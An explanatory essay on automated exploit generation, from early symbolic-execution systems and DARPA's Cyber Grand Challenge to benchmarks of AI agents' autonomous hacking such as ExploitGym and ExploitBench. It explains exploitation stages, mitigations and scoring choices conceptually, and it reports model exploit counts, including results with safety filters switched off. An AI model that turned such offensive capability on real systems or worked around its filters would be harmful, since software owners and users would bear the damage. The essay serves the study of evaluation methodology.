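# What automated exploit generation teaches about measuring autonomous AI hacking

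## Bugs, exploits and what a hacking test has to measure

Automated exploit generation uses computer programs to turn software flaws into working attacks. Most software contains mistakes, called bugs. A bug that an attacker could use to break the software's security rules is a vulnerability. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have, such as a private file or control of the machine. People have written exploits by hand for decades. Since 2008, researchers have also built systems that write them, first with software testing methods and more recently with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

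Defenders can use such systems too, because a working exploit shows which bugs need fixing first. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) therefore call the ability dual-use in *ExploitGym*, a large set of exploitation tasks for AI. Governments and AI companies now test how well models can attack software, and they act on the results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. How far people can rely on such a result depends on what the test measured, because "hacking" covers a series of rather different steps.

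### One flaw, followed to the end

Suppose every computer in a company has the same photo viewer. When it opens an old and rare type of image file, it copies the picture's caption into a fixed amount of memory, but the programmer forgot to check that the caption fits.

The attacker first needs the viewer to run the faulty lines. That takes a file of the rare type that passes every check the viewer makes before it gets to the caption. Nothing has broken yet, and an ordinary old photo with a short caption gets this far too.

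To crash the viewer, the caption must also be long enough that the copy spills into memory that holds something else. A file that does this is a proof of vulnerability (PoV). It shows that the flaw is real, but the attacker may have done no more than make the photo viewer close.

Corrupting memory at random is easier than corrupting it usefully. The attacker next wants an exploit primitive, a partial ability that works on demand, such as reading memory that should be private. To get one, the attacker has to know what lies next to the caption in memory and predict how the viewer will behave once its data is corrupted.

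The attacker also faces mitigations, which are general defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. One common mitigation shuffles the layout of memory each time a program starts, so what the attacker learned about the layout in one run is useless in the next. Another, the sandbox, confines a program so that damage inside it cannot spread. Getting past these defences may take further primitives or a second flaw. The attacker must do so before they can run code of their own choosing on the machine, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. For that to happen, every earlier step has to work in the right order in a single run.

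The attacker still controls only one employee's computer. To reach the company's database, they have to get through other machines and obtain other people's passwords, in a network they have never seen and where somebody may be watching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a cyber range (a simulated network for practice attacks) called The Last Ones to test this last stage. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

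*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far AI models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran the flawed code in all 41 cases and triggered the flaw in 27. It built an exploit primitive inside V8's sandbox in 13 cases and one that reached outside it in 2. In the main set-up, it never ran code of its own choosing. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, did so on 18 flaws. Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox on 21 flaws, including those 18, which suggests the steps were not equally difficult. For that model, getting outside the sandbox was the hard part, and it could usually run its own code once it had done so.

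Security researchers divide this chain into discovery (finding a flaw) and exploitation (turning a known flaw into an attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating the two, and an older experiment shows why. A Carnegie Mellon University team took the 1,168 programs in one folder of a 2012 version of the Linux-based system Debian and fed each a series of crude inputs. The team's *Automatic Exploit Generation* reports that 13 minutes of this produced 756 crashes, caused by 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. The team had set out to automate the much harder task of determining which bugs an attacker could use.

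Being good at exploiting vulnerabilities does not guarantee finding many of them either. Epoch AI reports that when Mythos Preview examined the code library curl, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Many people and several AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find. The two skills do help each other, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

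### Three ways to reach a rare branch

Godefroid (2020), in *Fuzzing*, explains the older methods of discovery with a toy program that amounts to this:

```
read a whole number x
y = x + 3
if y equals 13, crash
otherwise, finish normally
```

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, some of them malformed. A fuzzer that picks x at random from all 32-bit numbers has one chance in 2^32, about 4.3 billion, of triggering the crash on each try. At one try a second, the expected wait is 136 years. A cleverer fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and varies those, but that doesn't help here, because 9 reaches no more new code than 9 million does. Fuzzing is therefore weak at finding bugs that depend on a rare, exact condition. It works better on real file formats. Godefroid notes that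 fuzzers usually start from well-formed files and change a few bytes, and that this alone has exposed thousands of vulnerabilities. Each find comes with an input that reproduces it, so false alarms are not a problem.

Symbolic execution solves such conditions with algebra. The tool treats x as an unknown and follows the program line by line, so that y becomes "x + 3". At the branch, it follows both paths and records the condition for each: x + 3 = 13 for the crash and x + 3 ≠ 13 for the normal ending. It then passes the first condition to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, and the solver returns x = 10. Microsoft's tool SAGE combines this method with ordinary runs. It would run the toy program with, say, x = 0, record the condition that this run met, reverse it and solve for a new input. According to Godefroid, SAGE found about a third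 of the bugs that file fuzzing found during the development of Windows 7, and everything else had missed them because Microsoft typically ran SAGE last.

One obstacle for symbolic execution is the number of paths. Each new branch can double it, so thirty branches in a row can make more than a billion paths, and a loop adds branches each time it repeats. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) lists other obstacles. Solvers struggle with some kinds of arithmetic, and real programs call outside code. Suppose the toy program sent x to an outside library and branched on the reply. A tool that cannot follow the library's code has no formula relating the reply to x, so it cannot solve for the x that leads to each branch. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still names constraint solving as the largest bottleneck on big programs.

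A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It receives a task, runs a command or opens a file, sees the result and chooses the next action. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. On the toy program, an agent can read the four lines, subtract 3 from 13, run the program with 10 and see it crash. On a larger program, it can skip the irrelevant parts, guess where the flaw is and test the guess, as a person would. It can also use the older methods, and Wang and colleagues saw a few agents set up their own fuzzing when the flaw they were working on looked hopeless.

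Unlike a solver's answer, which follows from the conditions it received, an agent's answer is a guess, though often a good one, until the program has run. The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 flaws in ExploitBench, with a median of two successes in three tries per flaw. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that the flaw was unexploitable, and that Opus 4.7 had fewer successes than the older Opus 4.6.

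### Seven choices behind every score

Anyone who builds a hacking test has to choose the target, what information the attacker gets, how success is checked, which mitigations are in place, whether a defender responds, the budget, and the denominator for the score. Each choice can change the score a lot even when the system under test stays the same.

Many tests borrow their targets from capture-the-flag contests (CTFs), in which players win by retrieving a secret string from a system that the organisers made vulnerable. *PACEbench* (2025) criticises such tests for a "presumption of guilt", meaning that the player knows a flaw is there. An attacker facing real software has no such assurance. The testing company Irregular therefore uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws in its FrontierCyber suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model solved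 86 of 226 such challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Simulated networks can also omit planted flaws. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs.

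The information given to the agent matters as much. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about yet, and an n-day is one already disclosed or patched. Tests built on n-days can spare the agent some or all of the work of discovery. ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw and by default withholds the patch. ExploitBench supplies the patch and leaves the agent to find a triggering input. Neither result is much evidence of how the same agent would do with only the source code.

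A hacking test needs a way to decide whether an attempt succeeded, which researchers call an oracle. A crash is easy to detect but is only an early step toward a full exploit. A secret that only an intruder could read is better evidence, but it does not show how the intruder got in. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second AI agent that reads the record and judges whether the attacker used the assigned flaw. Oracles also need protection from the systems they grade. Lee and Brumley had to close a loophole in an early prototype that would have let a submission fake a crash.

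Switching the mitigations off makes a test easier to build and pass. Wang and colleagues first ran their test with mitigations off, then repeated the successful attempts with the standard ones on. The number of successful exploits by Mythos Preview fell from 107 to 25 on ordinary programs, from 38 to 17 on V8 and from 12 to 3 on the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system.

Most tests have no defender. AISI says that nobody defends The Last Ones and that models are not penalised for setting off alarms. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. In two scenarios, the attacker captured every flag without a defender and none against the best defence. In a military scenario, the number of machines it captured fell from 16 to none. In an office-style network, it still took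 more than half of what it had taken before. Several of the paper's authors work for a company whose own model served as one of the defenders, and the best defence had full control of every machine from the start, which few real security teams have. Still, defenders also affect how far human attackers get. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which a team from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, broke into two organisations with permission. A water facility noticed quickly and shut the team out, while a government body had alerts but did not act on them.

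Budgets are set in hours, dollars, attempts or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), testers from the UK, the EU and Australia jointly examined which settings like these change the results of agent tests, using a baseline of ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports runs on The Last Ones of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found Mythos Preview still improving at that limit. A tight budget hurts some systems more than others. When Wang and colleagues raised their limit from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview kept finding exploits. Lee and Brumley instead count turns, each made up of a round of thinking and one use of a tool, because time limits put models with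 slow servers at a disadvantage and cost limits do the same to expensive models.

Finally, a success rate depends on which flaws are counted in the denominator. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of ExploitGym's 898 flaws, or 17%, but some of the 898 may be impossible to exploit. The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60 to 70% of them allow code execution with the mitigations off. At the midpoint of that range, the 157 successes would be 27% of the flaws that allow code execution.

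### When a score tracks real capability

A test tracks real-world capability if its scores rank systems in the same order as their performance against real targets, and if high scores predict success against those targets and low scores predict failure.

A test can rank systems correctly and still be a poor forecast of how they would perform against defended software. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 finish in the same order whether the mitigations are off or on. But GPT-5.4 succeeds 54 times without mitigations and only 3 times with them, so the first figure would have been a very bad forecast for defended software. A test also stops ranking the best systems reliably when it is saturated, meaning that they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI thinks some observers saw little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 partly because many of the tests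 they relied on were nearly saturated.

Low scores need the same suspicion. With OpenAI's ordinary safety filters on, GPT-5.5 failed at ExploitGym under the standard instructions, but it produced 120 exploits with the filters off. The first result is a fair measure of the product as sold, but it is useless for judging what the model could do for someone who got around the filters.

"Real targets" also needs a more precise definition, since it could mean anything from a neglected office server to an up-to-date phone. AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Irregular similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in widely used software but had no success against fully hardened targets.

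## The first automatic exploit generators, 2008 to 2014

David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and various colleagues built three early exploit generators, all based on symbolic execution. The 2008 system started from a software patch. AEG (2011) started from source code, the code programmers write. Mayhem (2012) needed only the binary, the file a computer runs. The three papers report success on 5, 14 and 29 programs, and none lists a program on which its system failed altogether. The significance of these results depends on where the programs came from and what the researchers accepted as an exploit.

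### Working backwards from a patch

Comparing a patched program with its old version reveals what the maintainers changed. Suppose they fix the photo viewer's flaw by adding a line that rejects captions of more than 100 characters. An image that the new line rejects will probably break the old version, which many people will still be running. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automated this reasoning in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*.

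Their system uses a rule for what counts as breaking a program, and looks for an input that breaks the old version but not the patched one. An off-the-shelf comparison tool lists the checks that the patch added. For each check, the system collects the conditions for reaching it and failing it, and a constraint solver searches for an input that meets them. The system then runs the old program on that input to see whether the program breaks.

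The hard part is choosing which paths to the check to include. The team tried three methods. The single-path method records an ordinary run that reaches the check and solves for that path alone. It is quick, but other conditions along the path may make it impossible to fail the check. The all-paths method puts every path into one formula, which can be too big to solve. The combined method follows a recorded run part of the way and considers all paths from there. For a flaw in Windows' networking code, the solver took about 20 seconds on a formula covering 496 paths. When the team began considering all paths one procedure earlier, the number of paths rose to 10,416 and the solver ran out of memory.

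| Flawed Microsoft component | Effect of the first generated input | Methods that worked | Shortest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface library (DSA_SetItem) | Crash | All three | 378 seconds |
| Web server filter (ASPNet_Filter) | Disclosure of protected files | Single path | 28 seconds |
| Networking code (IGMP) | Frozen computer | Combined | 186 seconds |
| Graphics engine (GDI) | Crash | All three | 119 seconds |
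| PNG image reader | Crash | Combined | 131 seconds |

Brumley and colleagues call any input that breaks the safety rule an exploit, so an input that only crashes the program counts. Only the web server input immediately gave an attacker something of value. For the three flaws that began with a crash, the team reports taking control of the program after repeated attempts but does not say how many. The times in the table cover only the period up to the first input. The system had no automatic test for leaked files or a frozen computer, so the researchers confirmed those two results by hand.

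The times also apply only if the attacker is already working on the right check. This matters fairly little, because a simple ranking put the right check first in four cases and third in the other, and an attacker with many computers could try them all at once. A more serious restriction is that the method works only on patches that add a check. It would have failed if the photo viewer's makers had fixed the bug by reserving more memory for captions.

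The researchers wanted to change how companies distribute patches. Earlier measurements had shown that 80% of computers took about 24 hours to check Microsoft's update service for a new patch, while an attacker with this system might need only minutes. The team suggested sending out encrypted patches and releasing the key once everybody had a copy. Five examples are enough to support that argument, since defenders have to plan for what an attacker might manage, but too few to estimate how often the method works on a new patch.

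### Two conditions in one formula

*AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) set a stricter standard for success. The system had to open a shell, the command prompt from which a user can start any other program. The paper expresses the task as a search for an input ε that satisfies two conditions together:

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

The bug condition, Π_bug, holds if the input takes the program down a path where it breaks a safety rule, for instance by writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. The exploit condition, Π_exploit, holds if the attacker's code is then intact in memory and the computer runs it next. In the photo viewer, any caption that is long enough meets the bug condition, but very few of those captions would also meet the exploit condition.

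Some bugs can never meet it. The paper describes a program that copies 12 bytes into a space declared as 10 bytes. That is a mistake, but a modern compiler (the tool that turns source code into a binary) would typically round the space up to 16 bytes, so the copy does no damage. Nobody could tell this from the source code alone.

AEG therefore uses both the source code and the binary. It searches the source code for bugs, because source code still has the variables and functions that make a large program manageable. When it finds a bug, it runs the binary to see how the computer arranges the memory. The solver then looks for an input that meets both conditions, and AEG runs the program on that input to check that a shell opens. If no input meets both conditions, AEG goes back to searching for bugs.

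A flaw that can be exploited one way can usually be exploited in many. AEG produced 3,265 different exploits in an hour for one flaw in iwconfig, a Linux tool for wireless settings. A count of exploits is therefore meaningful only if each flaw is counted once, as in the paper's main figure of 16.

### Making the search smaller

The formula does not help if the system never reaches the bug. AEG addresses this mainly with a precondition, which restricts the inputs it considers. If a program makes N yes-or-no decisions about its input, copies up to S characters in a loop and then makes M more decisions, plain symbolic execution may have to follow 2^N × S × 2^M paths. With ten decisions before the loop, ten after it and a 500-character limit, that is about 524 million paths.

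Exploits for this kind of flaw need long inputs, so AEG can require every input to have the maximum length. The loop then always runs the same number of times, which removes the factor S and leaves about a million paths. The user can also fix the first few characters, which settles the decisions that depend on them. Fixing the first eight would leave about two million paths, and fixing the entire input leaves one. A precondition excludes no exploits as long as all of them satisfy it, but Avgerinos and colleagues accepted stricter preconditions that might exclude some.

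Of the remaining paths, AEG first tries those on which it has already found a harmless mistake, on the theory that a programmer who made one mistake may have made another a few lines later.

Some preconditions are hints from a human, so they are part of the test conditions. AEG needed no hints for 10 of its 16 exploits because it computed the maximum input lengths itself. For five others, the user specified part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address. For the last one, the user supplied a nearly complete input.

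Mayhem, which Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues (2012) presented in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, had to search without source code, which made two problems more pressing. The first was memory. A symbolic execution tool can keep a copy of the program's state for every unfinished path, which is fast until the memory is full. It can instead follow one path at a time and restart the program for each, which repeats a lot of work. On the small Linux program echo, covering every path took 1,400 seconds with restarts and about 25 seconds with every state kept in memory.

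Mayhem switches between the two. It follows many paths together until it reaches a memory limit, then saves some of them as short records of the conditions collected so far. To resume a path, it runs the program at normal speed to the saved point and continues from there, without working out the conditions again. In an hour-long test on a Windows program, this was ten times as fast as restarting for every path.

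The second problem arises when the input determines where in memory the program looks. For example, a program that converts text to lower case might look up each letter in a table. Some earlier tools picked a single position in the table, which ruled out most inputs. Others treated the whole memory as unknown, which made the formulas very slow to solve. Mayhem works out the range of positions the input could select and gives the solver only that range, unless it is very large. It can also compress the 256 entries of a lower-case table into three simple expressions. Mayhem needed this treatment of memory to exploit 12 of the 29 programs in the paper, and without it had produced no exploit for them after several hours.

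Mayhem's run times ranged from about 2 seconds for iwconfig to 13,260 seconds, or nearly four hours, for a Windows program called Dizzy. The median was 22 seconds. But for ten of the programs, including Dizzy, Mayhem started from an input that already crashed the program, so someone else had already found the flaw. The researchers gradually shortened this input for six programs that needed one, and removing a single character was sometimes enough to make Mayhem fail to find the flaw within the time limit.

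### Where the programs came from

Avgerinos and colleagues picked their 14 programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities. Their results table contains only programs that AEG exploited and does not show how many others they tried. The two zero-days were in expect and htget, which were on the list because of other flaws. Both zero-days involved settings that a local user controls, and Avgerinos and colleagues concede that such attacks are mostly "not terribly exciting".

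Cha and colleagues likewise downloaded 29 programs they knew to be vulnerable, and Mayhem exploited all of them. AEG had already exploited nine of the 29. Mayhem also found two zero-days, in FreeRadius and Gnugol. These results show that the method works on real software, but they don't show whether it would work on the next program someone tried.

The group later ran a test without that bias. In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting* (Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues, 2014), it tested all 33,248 programs it could extract from Debian's main software collection. It used a new system, MergePoint, which can cover all the paths through a stretch of code with one formula. MergePoint found 11,687 distinct bugs. In 224 of them, the input overwrote the record of which instruction the computer should run next, and the researchers confirmed exploits that opened a shell for 152, or about one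 in 77 of all the bugs found.

This is not a success rate either, because most of the other bugs may have been useless to any attacker. *Automatic Exploit Generation* gives the number of exploitable bugs for its smaller Debian experiment, which produced 52 bugs from crude inputs. The researchers examined those bugs by hand and judged five to be exploitable. Mayhem produced exploits for four, each in under half a minute. It failed on the fifth because a single redundant condition overwhelmed the solver. Once the team deleted that condition, Mayhem needed less than five seconds. Five bugs is a tiny sample, and the same team built the tool and judged the bugs, but four out of five is the most informative success rate in this early work.

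### What a shell proves

Unlike a crash, a shell proves that the attacker can control what happens next. A machine can also easily check for one, so Mayhem's reports contain no false alarms about whether a bug can be used to run code. However, AEG treats a bug as unexploitable if its formula has no solution, even though a person might find another way to use it.

A shell may still be worthless to an attacker. Fourteen of AEG's 16 exploits were local, meaning the attacker must already be able to run programs or supply files on the machine. A local exploit of iwconfig is serious because the tested version ran with full administrator rights and passed them on to the shell. Exploiting a program that runs with the user's own rights gives the attacker nothing new. *Automatic Exploit Generation* uses a flaw in acpi_listen, a small Linux utility, as its main example, partly because publishing an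 exploit for it would do little damage.

All of AEG's and Mayhem's listed exploits used one of two classic kinds of flaw. In a stack overflow, excess data overwrites the stored address that the program will return to. In a format string flaw, the program treats a user's text as instructions on how to print something. Stack overflows account for 14 of AEG's 16 exploits and 25 of Mayhem's 29.

Neither system tried to bypass two defences that were already common, randomizing the memory layout and preventing the computer from running data as code. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that these "will likely protect systems against exploits we generate". The group had a separate tool, Q, for adapting exploits to such defences, but did not use it in the Mayhem tests. The reported successes were therefore against software without these protections.

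In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2014, the group described the research as in its infancy and unable to produce "weapons-grade exploits for an arbitrary program". Most published results involved fairly simple bugs that a program reached within a few thousand lines of execution, while attackers typically needed exploits for complicated bugs in large programs such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader.

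### Heelan's objection

The 2011 paper had gone further and claimed to have refuted the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to find and exploit new vulnerabilities. Sean Heelan, who had built a similar generator for his master's degree in 2009, disputed this on his blog. He wrote that flaws as simple as those AEG exploited had never posed such difficulty. He had seen people who had never used a debugger write comparable exploits after a couple of days in his employer's introductory class. AEG, he added, did not work at all on harder flaws. The paper included no human baseline against which to test his criticism.

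Heelan later made a more basic criticism in *PhD Thesis*, a post about his doctoral research. He argues that all these systems, including his own first one, treat exploitation as a two-phase process. They first find a path to a point that looks exploitable, which nearly always means the input has overwritten a return address. They then try to turn that input into an exploit by rewriting some of its bytes. Human exploit writers seldom work this way. Once they understand a bug, they usually discard most of the crashing input and use the bug as one part of a larger, multi-stage program.

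To get past a shuffled memory layout, for example, the attacker may first need to make the photo viewer reveal where things are in memory, and then use that to corrupt the right place. If the crashing image does not make the viewer reveal anything, rearranging its caption will not help. Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles made the general point in *SMT Solvers for Software Security* (2012) that a solver can only use the information in its formula, so a faster solver cannot make up for a formula that leaves out how memory behaves.

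The criticism is slightly unfair to AEG and Mayhem, which can move on to other paths when one fails. The formula also does not require two phases, since an exploit condition could in principle describe an attack with several stages. But in practice, both systems had to complete the whole attack on the path that contained the bug.

The group's own statements about the heap, the memory that a program reserves as it runs, support Heelan. To exploit a heap overflow, an attacker often has to arrange this memory beforehand, through actions that are not on the crashing path. In 2011, Avgerinos and colleagues called heap overflows a "straight-forward extension" of AEG. A year later, Cha and colleagues left them to future work and said it was an open question whether their techniques would scale to such exploits in bigger programs. In 2014, the group wrote that heap overflows on modern systems posed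 "difficult challenges". Heelan later built generators that divide the work into stages. He sees the two-phase flaw in every system that entered the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automatic hacking systems, including the winner, Mayhem.

If Heelan is right, the early success counts measure how many flaws a system could exploit in one step from a single path. Adding more old stack overflows would raise the count without bringing the system closer to attacks that need several stages. Failures are also hard to interpret. MergePoint found 72 flaws that overwrote the next-instruction record but for which the team did not confirm a shell. An attacker might still have been able to use some of them in combination with something else.

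## The Cyber Grand Challenge and its scoring rules

The builders of the first exploit generators chose their own test programs, and when a generator failed on a bug, it was often unclear whether the bug was exploitable. In 2013 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that removed both problems. The organisers commissioned new programs with planted vulnerabilities, and each program's author had to supply a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for every one. The contestants were cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find, prove and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

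### An operating system with seven calls

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system created for the contest. Programs use system calls to get services from their operating system, and Linux has hundreds of these calls. DECREE had no files and only seven system calls, which let a program send data, receive it, wait for it, reserve and release memory, get random numbers and stop.

Because DECREE had so few system calls, a team could describe all of them to its symbolic execution tools, which removed the usual obstacle of outside code. Team Shellphish, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports in *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017) that many of its members thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible. The team also admits that its system could handle Linux programs only if they used very few system calls.

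More than a hundred teams entered. In the qualifier, their systems had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, and any input that crashed a program counted as a PoV. Seven systems went on to the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to the official archive, Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

The final used 82 network services, each made up of one or more programs, and usually had 15 in play at once. A service stayed in play for an average of about 17 rounds, or 100 minutes. Every CRS ran its own copy of each service and could attack its rivals' copies, replace its own with a patched one, or filter the network traffic. The organisers made every replacement available to the other systems, so a careless patch could give a rival a new target.

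A PoV could no longer simply crash the service. It had to either crash it with two processor registers set to values the organisers' computer had specified, or read four consecutive bytes from a page of secret random data. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain in *House Rules* that they chose these tests to stand in for running code remotely and stealing a secret. Both are closer to exploit primitives than to full exploits. The attacker did not have to open a shell, and DECREE by default let data run as code, which ordinary systems had long prevented.

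### Fuzzing and symbolic execution in turns

Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, looked for bugs with a tool called Driller. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program as a set of compartments separated by checks for exact values. A fuzzer explores a compartment quickly but is unlikely to guess the value that leads to the next one. Symbolic execution can work out that value, but a whole program has too many paths for it to explore.

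It fuzzes until the fuzzer stops finding new code, then retraces the fuzzer's most useful inputs with symbolic execution. Each input has fixed values, so there is only one path to follow. When that path passes a branch the fuzzer never took, a constraint solver looks for an input that takes it. The fuzzer then restarts from the new input.

One program in the qualifier analysed electrical designs. Its first input had to be one of two exact numbers, out of more than four billion possibilities, and the fuzzer got stuck there after covering 58 small blocks of code. The solver supplied both numbers. The fuzzer soon got stuck at another check, and after the solver got past it, the fuzzer covered 271 more blocks before getting stuck again. Driller crashed the program after about two and a quarter hours.

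Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 of the qualifier's programs, with up to 24 hours for each. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16, fuzzing alone crashed 68 and Driller crashed 77. The fuzzer got stuck on 41 programs, and symbolic execution helped it get further in only 13 of them, so most of Driller's crashes came from ordinary fuzzing. The top team in the qualifier also crashed 77, but Stephens and colleagues concede having had more time than that team to prepare and refine their tool.

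Michal Zalewski, who wrote AFL, the fuzzer inside Driller, called the contest programs "probably a legit benchmark" in a mailing-list thread started by Eißfeldt (2016). But he said that finding new bugs in real, heavily fuzzed software would be stronger validation.

Mayhem, which Brumley's company ForAllSecure entered, also combined its symbolic execution with a fuzzer. Defense One (2016) reported that the two parts shared a database of inputs that had reached interesting code. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that by the end of the contest, fuzzing had found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33%. That split understates the value of symbolic execution, which often led the fuzzer to the code where the fuzzer then found the bug.

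The systems still had to turn crashes into PoVs. Mechanical Phish did this by modifying the crashing input without working out what had caused the bug, the approach Heelan criticised. During the final it found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced only 15 exploits. A stray line of code had disabled its attacks on services made of several programs, and Team Shellphish blames the rest of the shortfall on scheduling problems that it never identified. The count of 15 therefore reflects faults in the team's software as well as how good its methods were.

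### Availability × security × evaluation

In both events, the score for one service was a product:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Price and colleagues scored each service by multiplying three terms, so that excelling at one would not be enough to win. Availability measured whether the service still worked properly, security measured whether it withstood attack, and evaluation rewarded successful attacks on others. A team's total score was the sum of its scores for all services and, in the final, for all rounds.

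| Term | Qualifier | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1, and always 0 in the round of a replacement |
| Security | 0 if the replacement stopped none of the authors' PoVs, otherwise between 1 and 2 | 2 if no rival's PoV succeeded in that round, otherwise 1 |
| Evaluation | 2 for a working PoV, otherwise 1 | 1 + (rivals successfully attacked ÷ 6) |

Without the availability term, the perfect patch would be a program that does nothing. The organisers therefore ran many tests on each replacement program and measured how much extra memory, processor time and file space it used. The availability score was the lower of the function and performance results. In the qualifier, up to 10% extra memory or processor time carried no penalty, and 100% extra reduced availability to zero.

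The qualifier's security term was 1 + ½(R + C) for any replacement that stopped at least one of the challenge authors' PoVs. R was the score against those PoVs, and C was 1 if the replacement stopped every rival's PoV and 0 otherwise. A replacement that worked perfectly and stopped all the challenge authors' PoVs, but failed to stop one rival's PoV, had a security score of 1 + ½(1 + 0) = 1.5. If the system also supplied a working PoV, it scored 1 × 1.5 × 2 = 3 out of a possible 4. A system that returned the original program scored zero, even if it supplied a working PoV.

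The organisers made the authors' PoVs compulsory to prevent a team from raising its own security score by registering several fake entrants and having them submit PoVs it already knew how to stop.

For the final, Price and colleagues dropped the authors' PoVs because they expected patches to make them useless after the first round. The security score now depended only on whether a rival breached the service. A system that kept a service fully available, was not breached, and successfully attacked three of its six rivals scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 for that service. A breach by even one rival would have halved this to 1.5. A system that did nothing scored 2 if nobody breached the service and 1 if somebody did. The scoreboard multiplied these figures by 100, so a service could earn at most 400 points in a round.

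### When a patch pays

Replacing a service cost a round at zero. Suppose that rivals breach a service in every round and its owner never attacks anyone. If the owner leaves it alone, it earns 1 a round, or n over n rounds. A perfect replacement earns nothing in the first round and 2 in every round after that, so it is worth making if

2(n − 1) > n, which means n > 2.

After two rounds, the owner's total is the same with or without the patch, and from the third round on it is higher with the patch. If a flawed patch reduces availability to 0.75, the owner needs more than three rounds to come out ahead. At 0.5, the patched service scores 1 per round, the same as the breached one, so the owner never makes up for the lost round.

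If rivals breach a service only some of the time, a perfect patch gains more points than it loses when they would otherwise have succeeded in more than two of the remaining rounds. Such services were rare. Price and colleagues report that competitors proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable. Replacing any of the other 62 lost a team up to 200 points.

Shellphish had wrongly assumed that about 70% of services would be exploited in the final, because systems in the qualifier had crashed about that share of the programs. Mechanical Phish therefore patched almost everything, and the rounds it lost by doing so reduced its score by about 17,000 points. Its patches also did worse than they had in testing. It produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17 of those patches, 10 because they broke the service and 7 because they slowed it too much.

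Team Shellphish later recalculated its score under other patching strategies. Its system, Mechanical Phish, came third with 254,452 points. If it had never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second. If it had patched each service only after attacking it, it would have scored 271,506 and come first. The system could thus have finished first, second or third with the same ability to find and exploit bugs. The team estimates that its patching strategy cost it $1.25 million in prize money.

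The seven systems together succeeded against 20 of the 82 services. This figure is more informative than any success count from the early exploit generators, because every service had a flaw that its author had already proved. The systems had less time for each service than in the qualifier and had to meet a stricter standard of proof, so the result is weak evidence of how many services they could have crashed. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) gives the number of services as 87 and attributes the low success rate to the limits of the underlying techniques. Bugs like the ones in Mechanical Phish must also have contributed.

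### The only winning move

Team Shellphish published the final scores together with its own count of successful attacks:

| System (team) | Points | Services exploited | Flags captured | Own services breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 11 | 187 | 16 |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 4 | 214 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 402 | 12 |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 6 | 265 | 15 |
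| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 9 | 392 | 16 |
| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 2 | 22 | 18 |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 6 | 210 | 17 |

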